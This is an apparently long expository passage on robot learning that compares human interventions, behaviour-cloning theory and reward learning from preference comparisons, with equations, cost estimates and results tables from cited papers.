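A practical compromise is to have a person watch the robot work under its own policy, take over when something goes wrong, and steer it back on course. The recording of this intervention shows the person controlling the robot and responding to real feedback, starting from a state that the robot's own mistakes produced. Researchers often call this human-gated DAgger, because the person decides when to step in. Some of DAgger's theory no longer applies, because it assumes labels for all the states the policy visits, not only those after the person takes over.

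*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The operator holds a small leader arm that costs about $1,000 to build. While the policy is in control, motors move the leader arm to match the robot, so the operator's hand is already in the right place when they take over. The system records only the stretches under human control. Once it has enough, it trains the policy further on these recordings and the original demonstrations, then puts the robot back to work. The training takes less than ten minutes.

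The researchers began with 25 demonstrations of each of two tasks: sorting coloured cubes into matching containers, and dropping a disk over a pole with 2 mm to spare. They then added either 25 more full demonstrations or 25 corrections, and tested each policy 50 times:

| Training data | Sorting cubes | Disk on pole |
|---|---|---|
| 25 demonstrations | 24% | 54% |
| 50 demonstrations | 40% | 60% |
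| 25 demonstrations, 25 keyboard corrections | 48% | 66% |
| 25 demonstrations, 25 VR corrections | 62% | 74% |
| 25 demonstrations, 25 leader-arm corrections | 64% | 86% |

In the disk task, the first policy failed more often at picking up the disk than at inserting it, although insertion would seem harder. It picked up the disk 70% of the time. Another 25 full demonstrations left that figure at 68%, while 25 leader-arm corrections raised it to 90%. The corrections helped more because the operators had watched the robot fail and could see which part of the task needed more data. The gains over full demonstrations were smaller in two simulated tasks, at four and five extra successes in 50 attempts, and could be due to chance.

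Corrections were also quicker to record. For the cubes, 25 full demonstrations took 1,233 seconds and 25 leader-arm corrections took 253. For the disk, the times were 474 and 227 seconds. Each cube correction took about ten seconds, compared with 49 for a full demonstration, so the totals probably leave out the time the operator spent watching the robot and waiting for a mistake. That wait may be long when the policy is fairly good, and the operator has to be paid for it.

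A correction is also harder to get right than a demonstration. If an operator fumbles a demonstration, they can reset the scene and try again. A robot's mistake leaves the disk tilted in the gripper in a way that nobody can reproduce exactly, so the correction should succeed first time. At the system's default setting, operators succeeded in only about 40% of attempts to put the disk on the pole. Yan and colleagues let the operator change the scale of the movements:

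$$x_{\text{robot}} = \alpha\,(x_{\text{leader}} - c_{\text{leader}}) + c_{\text{task}}$$

The two $x$ terms are the positions of the robot's gripper and the leader arm's handle, and the two $c$ terms are the centres of their workspaces. A 1 cm hand movement moves the robot 2 cm when $\alpha = 2$, which suits carrying things across a table, and 0.5 cm when $\alpha = 0.5$. In the recorded example, the typical sideways deviation while lining up the disk fell from 6.5 mm at the larger scale to 2.4 mm at the smaller one.

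Yan and colleagues' policy also can't handle several different ways of doing the same thing, so they advise operators to refine what the robot already does rather than introduce a new strategy. With this system, an operator who sees a better way to grip the disk should not demonstrate it.

### Is behaviour cloning enough after all?

DAgger and interventions add a person to the training loop on the grounds that behaviour cloning alone may go badly wrong over long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged that reasoning by showing that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task.

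The simplest case explains why. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the actions are discrete, like moves in a board game, and training picks one policy from a finite set $\Pi$ that includes the expert's own. Consider a bad candidate, one that would depart from the expert at some point in at least a fraction $q$ of attempts. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all of $n$ demonstrations is at most $(1-q)^n$, which is less than $e^{-qn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-qn}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

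$$n \ge \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{q}$$

With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and $q = 0.01$, about 1,840 demonstrations are enough to give 99% confidence that the policy will match the expert throughout at least 99% of attempts. The formula doesn't include $T$, so this holds whether an attempt has 100 steps or 10,000. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given, but a longer demonstration also contains more steps at which a bad candidate can differ from the expert and be ruled out, which compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake.

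The extra cost is at most $qR$, where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of an attempt. If only success at the end counts, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task doesn't matter. If every step counts, $R$ is $T$, the number of steps, and the bound grows linearly with $T$, as in DAgger's guarantee. Foster and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood loss to extend the argument to large neural networks and to experts who vary their actions.

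One of the conditions is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this condition often fails in practice, for example because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. It also failed when the operators could see a block outside the robot's view.

The grid worlds met the conditions almost perfectly, since they had five discrete actions and the decision trees could represent the expert. This may be why DAgger's advantage disappeared with the decision trees. The advantage remained with the linear classifier, and the kart's policy was also linear.

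### Actions that never match exactly

The argument also requires the learned policy to match the expert's action exactly. A robot can play the same chess move as a person, but if the operator turned the wrist to 0.50 radians, the policy will output something like 0.5003 or 0.4998. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the usual way of counting errors doesn't work for such actions. In its example, a learner sees $n$ exact points on an unknown curve that isn't too steep. It can estimate the curve to within about $1/n$, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point is zero. Ross and Bagnell's measure therefore gives $\varepsilon = 1$ however good the policy is. Rounding the actions to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces small errors that can compound.

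So the question becomes how a tiny error grows. Simchowitz and colleagues look at systems that ought to be easy, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Formally, if two runs start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}' \rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1 - x_1' \rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u_k' \rVert$$

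for some constant $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They require this both of the system by itself and of the system with the expert in control. Even so, they prove that there are tasks in which a "simple" learned policy can end up with an error of at least

$$c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the size of error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations, and $c$ is a constant. $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's output can change as the state changes. A policy is simple here if it chooses each action as a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that is the same everywhere. Ordinary behaviour cloning with squared error produces such policies. The result covers every training method that works from recordings alone, including inverse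 reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy that comes out is simple.

A stripped-down example shows how a stable system can go wrong. Let $x$ be the pot's sideways drift and $u$ the correction, and suppose there are two possible robots:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t + u_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t - u_t$$

On either robot, the pot's drift $x$ shrinks by 40% per step without correction. An expert removes the drift in one step by applying $u = -0.6x$ on the first robot and $u = +0.6x$ on the second. If the learner picks the wrong correction, the drift instead grows by 20% per step, so 1 mm becomes 38 mm after 20 steps. The learner can't tell which robot it is controlling from demonstrations in which the pot never drifts.

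In this example, the learner could avoid the problem by never correcting anything. The actual proof uses more dimensions, so that a learner that did nothing would fail to imitate the expert even on the demonstrations. The learner therefore has to react, and however it reacts, its errors will grow on one of the two systems. If it knew how the system responds to its actions, it could rule out the policies that make errors grow.

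Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Behaviour cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and better still when it executed its actions in chunks of four or eight without observing the new state in between. But over time all the learned policies did worse than random commands or no commands at all, because in a stable system the errors from random commands die away, while those of a policy that reacts wrongly build up. Chunks probably help because they give the policy fewer chances to react. Many robot-learning systems, including ALOHA, already predict actions in chunks. The simulation also suggests that diffusion policies can help even when there is only one route to learn, although they are usually justified as a way to handle operators taking different routes.

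### How many demonstrations, and of what kind

The two theories are compatible, but they have very different implications for how many demonstrations a long task needs. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, a longer task need not require more demonstrations. In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, an error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step is multiplied by $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, over 100 steps. If the error on the expert's states falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, offsetting that growth takes 131 times as many demonstrations. For 200 steps, it takes about 17,000 times as many. In tasks with more dimensions, the error falls more slowly, so even more demonstrations are needed. The 1.05 figure comes from a system designed to be difficult, not from measurements of a real robot. Errors could grow much more slowly in a coffee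 robot, or they could grow faster. For systems where disturbances grow by themselves, like a broom balanced on a hand, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error, whatever type of policy it uses.

They also show that plain behaviour cloning avoids the explosion if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably steers back towards it. This is their most useful result for someone planning a data collection. By this standard, a hundred identical, perfect pours are poor training data. It would be better to start some pours with the pot in an awkward position, or to have someone nudge the arm while the operator works, so that the recordings include recoveries. This variety is different from the kind gained by recording in many kitchens. The result is also another reason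 not to keep only the shortest and smoothest recordings, since few of those would contain a recovery. The theorem doesn't give the number of nudges needed per hundred pours, so a team would have to find that out by testing the robot.

Spread-out demonstrations, DAgger and interventions all need an expert who can give the right action from a bad position, which is often harder than doing the task from a good one. For some behaviours, such as a simulated robot's backflip, no such expert exists.

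## Training an agent from comparisons instead of demonstrations

The case for comparisons is that people can judge behavior nobody can demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. Judging doesn't require a headset, a leader arm or weeks of practice. It also avoids the correspondence problem, because people compare the robot's own attempts, which contain only movements its body can make.

### Ranking attempts before 2017

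*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. Someone who wants a swarm to explore a building knows what the swarm should achieve, but usually not what each robot should do, and can't take a robot's place to demonstrate it. In the paper's method, the robot tries out a policy, an expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, and an algorithm fits a score to the rankings. The robot then looks for a policy that scores well or does something new, and shows it to the expert.

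The score is a weighted sum, $w \cdot u$, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but no engineer has to choose the features. Software groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and $u$ lists the fraction of an attempt the robot spent in each cluster. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the rankings directly, without fitting a score.

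A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings by choosing more carefully what to show. Many different weights $w$ fit the answers so far. For each candidate policy, the algorithm estimates the value of the better of two attempts, the candidate's and the best so far, under each of these weights and averages the results. This favours candidates that might be a large improvement. The paper compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after two rounds on a simulated cancer-treatment problem and after about seven on driving a car up a hill. APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match it on both.

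Both papers had the expert rank whole attempts. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) instead had the expert compare pairs of short snippets, which they considered easier to assess. Most snippets were ten time steps long, but those from a bicycle simulator were 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair started from the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state.

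All three papers used a program in place of a human expert, so none of them showed that real people's answers would be good enough. The policies were also small by later standards.

### The 2017 method

Reinforcement learning with large neural networks added a problem of scale. The agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to rate all of it would cost far too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a tiny sample and trained a reward model, a network that learns from these judgements to score behaviour, to rate everything else. Their method works as follows:

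1. The agent attempts the task under its current policy, which at first is random.
2. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from these rollouts and arranges them in pairs.
3. A judge watches both clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
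6. The changed policy produces new rollouts, software cuts new clips from them, and the judge answers again.

These steps run side by side, so the agent doesn't wait for the judge.

The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to every time step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the scores of the two clips. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

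$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the summed rewards are 2 and 1. Then

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} \approx 0.73$$

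so the model expects the judge to prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on it.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, so the method assumes that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. This lowers the prediction from 73% to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71%.

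Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

If the judge prefers the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If the judge calls a tie, both are 0.5. An answer of "can't tell" removes the pair from the data. In the example, with the allowance for random answers, choosing the first clip adds 0.35 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.23.

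The allowance matters most when the scores are far apart. Suppose the sums are 10 and 0 and the judge picks the second clip by mistake. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and adds 10 to the loss. With the allowance, the same mistake adds only 3.

To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the answers. They generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a rough shortcut, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

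Collecting new clips throughout training proved essential, because the improving agent soon reaches situations that early clips don't cover. A reward model trained only on early clips therefore suffers from distribution shift, much like a behaviour-cloning policy. In Pong, agents trained on such a model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

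### What the comparisons achieved

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a programmed reward. The researchers hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure the result. They also blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. For comparison with the human judges, they trained other agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward.

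| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | contractors (an author for two tasks) |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | contractors |
| Backflip, simulated one-legged robot | 900 | authors |
| Running on one leg, simulated two-legged robot | 800 | authors |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | authors |

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were generally between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. On one task they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which gave the agent a useful intermediate goal.

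The Atari results were more uneven. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained with human judges beat the same kind of agent trained on the true score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely scores, but the judges also rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front.

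The judges saw only about half of one percent of each agent's play during training. They compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 time steps, while each agent trained for 50 million.

In the best-known result, the one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for new behaviours like this by hand, so here comparisons made a behaviour possible as well as easier to teach.

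For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing to train the agent cost about $25. Halving the number of comparisons would save only $18, so there was already little to gain from using less of the judge's time.

These results come only from simulation. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, while the results with the program's answers are averages over three or five runs. Training was also less stable with the learned rewards than with the true reward, so a second run with the same judges might have gone noticeably better or worse.

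The contractors' job was also easier than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. For the one-legged robot, they were instructed to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and to break ties by height, which is close to a reward formula in words. The results show that people can apply a simple rule to short clips quickly and accurately enough to train an agent, but not that they would agree about a task without such a rule. The backflip comes closer to testing that, but the authors judged it themselves and knew how the algorithm worked. The evidence that it succeeded is a video and a short description, with no success rate.

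### Why cheap rollouts matter

The $25 computing bill covers all of the agent's practice, which was 50 million steps. At fifteen steps a second, the rate at which judges saw the clips, that is about 926 hours of play.

The same 926 hours of motion on the humanoid robot from the earlier worked example would take 9,260 hours of shifts if resetting the scene and other interruptions left it moving for 10% of each shift. That is more than three years of eight-hour days without a day off, slightly longer than the robot was supposed to last. At 70 yuan an hour for staff, equipment and supervision, the shifts would cost about 650,000 yuan ($93,000), compared with $36 for the judge.

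Household tasks differ from Atari games, and a robot that starts with some skill or can reset its own scene costs much less to train. But even 1% of the 650,000 yuan would buy more than seven hours of usable demonstrations at the earlier price of 875 yuan an hour. Zhao and colleagues' ALOHA robot needed only about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. A physical robot that starts with random movements may also break the mug, the pot or itself long before its attempts are good enough for a judge to compare usefully.

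Training from comparisons alone is a good choice in simulation but probably a poor one on a physical robot whenever an operator can do the task at all. Later work in robotics has mostly dealt with this by having the robot practice in a simulator or by starting from demonstrations.

### Comparisons for robot hands

A robot hand with many joints is a good candidate for training from comparisons because copying a human hand's movements onto it works badly. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained simulated hands without demonstrations on 20 tasks, such as passing an object from one hand to the other and opening a bottle.

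Reinforcement learning with a programmed reward could already do most of these tasks, but the hands moved strangely, with fingers twisted around each other or stretched too far. Five people watched pairs of attempts and said which looked more human. They made 1,000 comparisons per round at 10–20 seconds each, or roughly three to six hours of work. The reward model saw only the joint positions and commands of the hand, not the object, so one model could serve every task. The agent then trained on a combined reward:

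$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, c\, r_{\text{human}}$$

Here $r_{\text{human}}$ is the reward model's score, $c$ keeps it in proportion to the task reward, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. After four rounds, people's preference for the new policies over the original ones rose by 22.3%.

The judges in this study taught the robot style, but a programmer's formula still defined the task. The method also required practice that was easy to run in large amounts. In the first round, Ding and colleagues trained ten policies per task for 20,000 episodes each, or four million attempts over the 20 tasks.

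### Tuning vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models start by learning from demonstrations, so they avoid the long stretch of random practice. Comparisons can then refine their behavior. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *GRAPE* with OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on 320 demonstrations from a real robot arm: 220 of picking up and placing objects, 50 of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over. The robot then attempted 15 tasks five times each, and they kept the best and worst attempts at each task, 30 of the 75 in total.

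The method has no separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For a better attempt $\tau_w$ and a worse one $\tau_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

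where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\beta$ controls how far the second may move from the first. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. An attempt's score is now how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one was. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better attempt by 6 and lowers that of the worse one by 4, the scores differ by 1 and the predicted preference is the familiar 73%. Because the loss works directly on recorded attempts, the robot doesn't have to practise against a reward model for hundreds of hours.

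Software made the comparisons, rather than people. A vision-language model split each task into stages, such as grasping a grape, carrying it to a plate and putting it down. Other software located key points in the images, and the language model GPT-4o wrote formulas that penalised things like collisions or long paths. Each attempt's total score combined these penalties with whether the attempt succeeded and the probability the policy assigned to it.

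Each policy was tested in 300 trials over 30 tasks, many of them with new objects, instructions or surroundings. The tuned model succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 32.3% for the same model trained on demonstrations alone and 39.3% for a version that applied preference optimisation to single steps instead of whole attempts. The gap between the tuned model and the one trained on demonstrations alone is too large to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with recording another 75 demonstrations, so it is unclear which would have been the better use of the robot's time.

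Changing the formulas changed what the robot learned. These are the results on the real robot:

| Training | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Tuned for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Tuned for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Tuned for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

Zhang and colleagues automated the comparisons because they regard human annotation as slow and costly, but at 20 seconds a video, one person could have watched all 75 attempts in 25 minutes. The finer ranking does seem to have helped. In simulation, using the full score gave an average success rate of 43.1%, compared with 34.6% for pairing a random success with a random failure. A program becomes more useful when there are thousands of attempts to rank, or when the goal keeps changing.

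### Who compares now

Much of the later work also replaces the human judge with a language or vision-language model. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, cites several such methods, including *RL-VLM-F* (2024) and *LAPP* (2025). *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, cites *Preference VLM* (2025), which uses vision-language models to make this kind of training easier to scale. It also cites *Drive My Way* (2026), which applied preference tuning to a vision-language-action model for personalised driving. In that setting, Basu and colleagues found that passengers often didn't want a copy of their own driving style.

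Robotics researchers still use comparisons made by people. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) lists human preferences among their sources, along with teacher models, rankings by cost and the order of frames in a video. Frame order needs no labeling, presumably because a later frame of a successful attempt is assumed to be closer to the goal.

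*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) teaches a robot preferences without comparing attempts. It trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations with labels that describe how the person wanted the task done. The model learns both to follow such a preference and to recognise it in a recording. Someone still has to demonstrate a new task, but the model can label those demonstrations itself. On a real robot, this carried preferences over from picking and placing to pushing, and from air hockey to billiards. When the researchers shuffled the model's labels, the robot followed preferences poorly, so the labels had to match the behaviour.

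Having a program make the comparisons weakens the original argument for using them. A person comparing two coffee pours can object to something nobody thought to measure, such as a pot held so high that the coffee splashes. A scoring formula penalises only what its writer, human or GPT-4o, thought to include, which is the same difficulty as writing a reward. The efficiency version of GRAPE took fewer steps than the policy it started from but, on the real robot, collided more often. The difference is small and the simulated results went the other way, but tuning a robot to save steps does little to encourage it to go around obstacles.

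## What comparisons leave out

A judge who picks the better of two coffee pours doesn't have to say how much better it was, which moment made the difference, or what a good pour would look like if both were bad. The robot has to work this out through practice, which is expensive on a physical robot.

### How much one answer can carry

Leaving ties aside, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3–5 seconds per answer. At that speed, a judge gives 720–1,200 answers an hour, and at most that many bits.

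Mistakes lower this limit. If a judge gives the wrong answer at random with probability $e$, an answer can carry at most

$$C = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. When 10% of answers are wrong, $C$ is about 0.53. Almost half the information disappears, because the learner doesn't know which answers to distrust. An hour of judging then gives at most about 380–640 bits. (Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers amounts to only 5% wrong ones, which gives a limit of about 510–860 bits.)

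In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons provide "only a few hundred bits per hour". Their other figures are consistent with this estimate, since 750 answers an hour with 5–10% mistakes give at most about 400–535 bits. The real amount is lower because an answer the learner could have predicted carries less than a full bit.

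A demonstration records far more data than a comparison, but much of that data is redundant. An Atari player in these experiments chose one of 18 actions fifteen times a second, or 54,000 actions an hour. At up to $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits each, an hour of play could hold 225,000 bits. But players often hold the joystick in one direction for many steps, and if they make two unpredictable choices a second, the limit falls to about 30,000 bits. The 8,400 numbers in a twelve-second ALOHA recording are also largely predictable, because a joint is almost where it was a fiftieth of a second earlier. Some of the remaining information is wobble or an arbitrary choice, such as which side of the sugar bowl to pass, and a second demonstration that resembles the first adds little.

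An hour of demonstrations probably provides much more information than an hour of comparisons. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation.

A few hundred bits can be enough, though, if the goal is simple and the agent can practise. Picking one policy out of a million takes only 20 bits, and the one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, so the choices between clips supplied at most 900 bits. Having so few bits is a bigger constraint when the learner has to fit a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

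More informative answers aren't always more useful. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program. On the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than the exact rewards, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that the network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

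A choice between two clips also doesn't show how much better one is. A judge gives the same answer whether the clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it also gets pairs that link the two higher scores, such as 11 against 50 and 50 against 100. Ibarz and colleagues think this partly explains why their agents did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game. The comparisons didn't show how much more a player earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

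### What the agent has to find for itself

A judge can rank only what the agent has already tried. Suppose one clip in a thousand shows the robot touching the coffee pot. Among 6,800 random pairs of clips, about 14 would include such a clip. In all the others, the judge would be comparing two clips in which the robot never touches the pot. If only one clip in a million shows a touch, the judge will probably never see one.

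The judge can reward smaller steps, such as a gripper moving in the right direction. This helped in the racing game Enduro, but in Ibarz and colleagues' harder games it tended to trap agents in repetitive behaviour.

Their study tested what demonstrations add. It used nine Atari games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to get past several ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach the first key. An expert game tester had recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each game. The researchers compared four ways of training an agent without access to the score:

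- Imitation only: the agent learned from the demonstrations and never practised.
- Comparisons only: this was the 2017 method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.
- Demonstrations and comparisons: the agent first learned from the demonstrations, then practised to raise the reward model's score. During practice it kept training on the demonstrations too, with an extra loss that favoured the demonstrated actions.
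- Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic comparisons: software also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations, and always marked the demonstration as better.

Each method that used comparisons ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons, and the agents trained for 50 million steps. A program with access to the true score made most of the comparisons, and human contractors made them only for some runs of the third method.

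These are the average scores with 6,800 comparisons from the program:

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
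| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, made a clear difference, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. This suggests that the demonstrations helped mainly by taking the agent to places it would not have found on its own, rather than by teaching it each movement precisely.

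Adding comparisons to demonstrations also helped a lot. Agents trained on both beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games they did so regardless of the number of comparisons. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons made an agent that had learned from demonstrations much worse, and only the automatic comparisons reversed the decline.

Comparisons are responsible for only part of the exploration problem. A programmed reward is just as uninformative until the agent earns some of it. The learning algorithm also matters. With comparisons from a program and no demonstrations, Christiano and colleagues' kind of agent scored 0 in Enduro, while Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 1,600. But a demonstration can get the agent past a hard stretch where neither a programmed reward nor a judge's comparisons can help.

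### When demonstrations hurt

Demonstrations made agents worse at Enduro. The game tester averaged 641 points, less than the agents scored in every set-up, and an extra loss kept pulling the agents back towards the tester's driving. Gradually removing that loss during training raised the Enduro scores but lowered scores in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent still needed the guidance.

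In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the automatic comparisons caused the damage. A strong player digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks. The tester never did this and averaged 38 points. The automatic comparisons used to train the reward model nevertheless always ranked the tester's play above the agent's. Scores varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel.

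The method was also fragile. The researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own play. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations.

### What the demonstrations saved

Ibarz and colleagues report that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. Half as many take four and a half hours, and recording the demonstrations adds between 12 and 84 minutes. The paper's results can be compared across games by placing each score on a scale from random play to the best result for that game. On that scale, the lowest score with 3,400 comparisons plus demonstrations and automatic comparisons was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

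The saving depends on demonstrations being quick to record, as they are for Atari. The estimate counts only the length of the recordings, not failed attempts or the years an expert tester may have spent playing games. Atari also doesn't require anyone to reset a physical scene between attempts, as a robot working in a kitchen would. If a robot operator records for only 10% of a shift, 84 minutes of demonstrations takes 14 hours, more than all the judging. Most of the judging hours are also hypothetical, since a program did that judging instantly.

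### Attempts that someone has to pay for

On a physical robot, practice usually takes far more time than judging. If a pour takes twelve seconds and the robot spends 10% of a shift pouring, two pours take up four minutes of the shift. The judge needs about four seconds to choose between them. Cutting several clips from each pour would reduce the robot time needed per comparison, but the robot also needs time to practise between rounds of judging.

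Bad attempts waste time and can also cause collisions and spills. An operator giving a demonstration can stop when the pot is about to hit the mug. A judge comparing clips sees the collision only afterwards, so the robot has to make the mistake, possibly many times, before the reward model learns to discourage it.

Few measured times are available for robots. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences replaces the human judge with a programmed reward because of cost, except for a few demonstrations of unusual behaviour such as lifting a leg.

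*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports training a real six-jointed arm on five tasks, from pressing to assembly. Training with the paper's method took 63.0 minutes on average, compared with 80.7 for HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person intervenes during practice.

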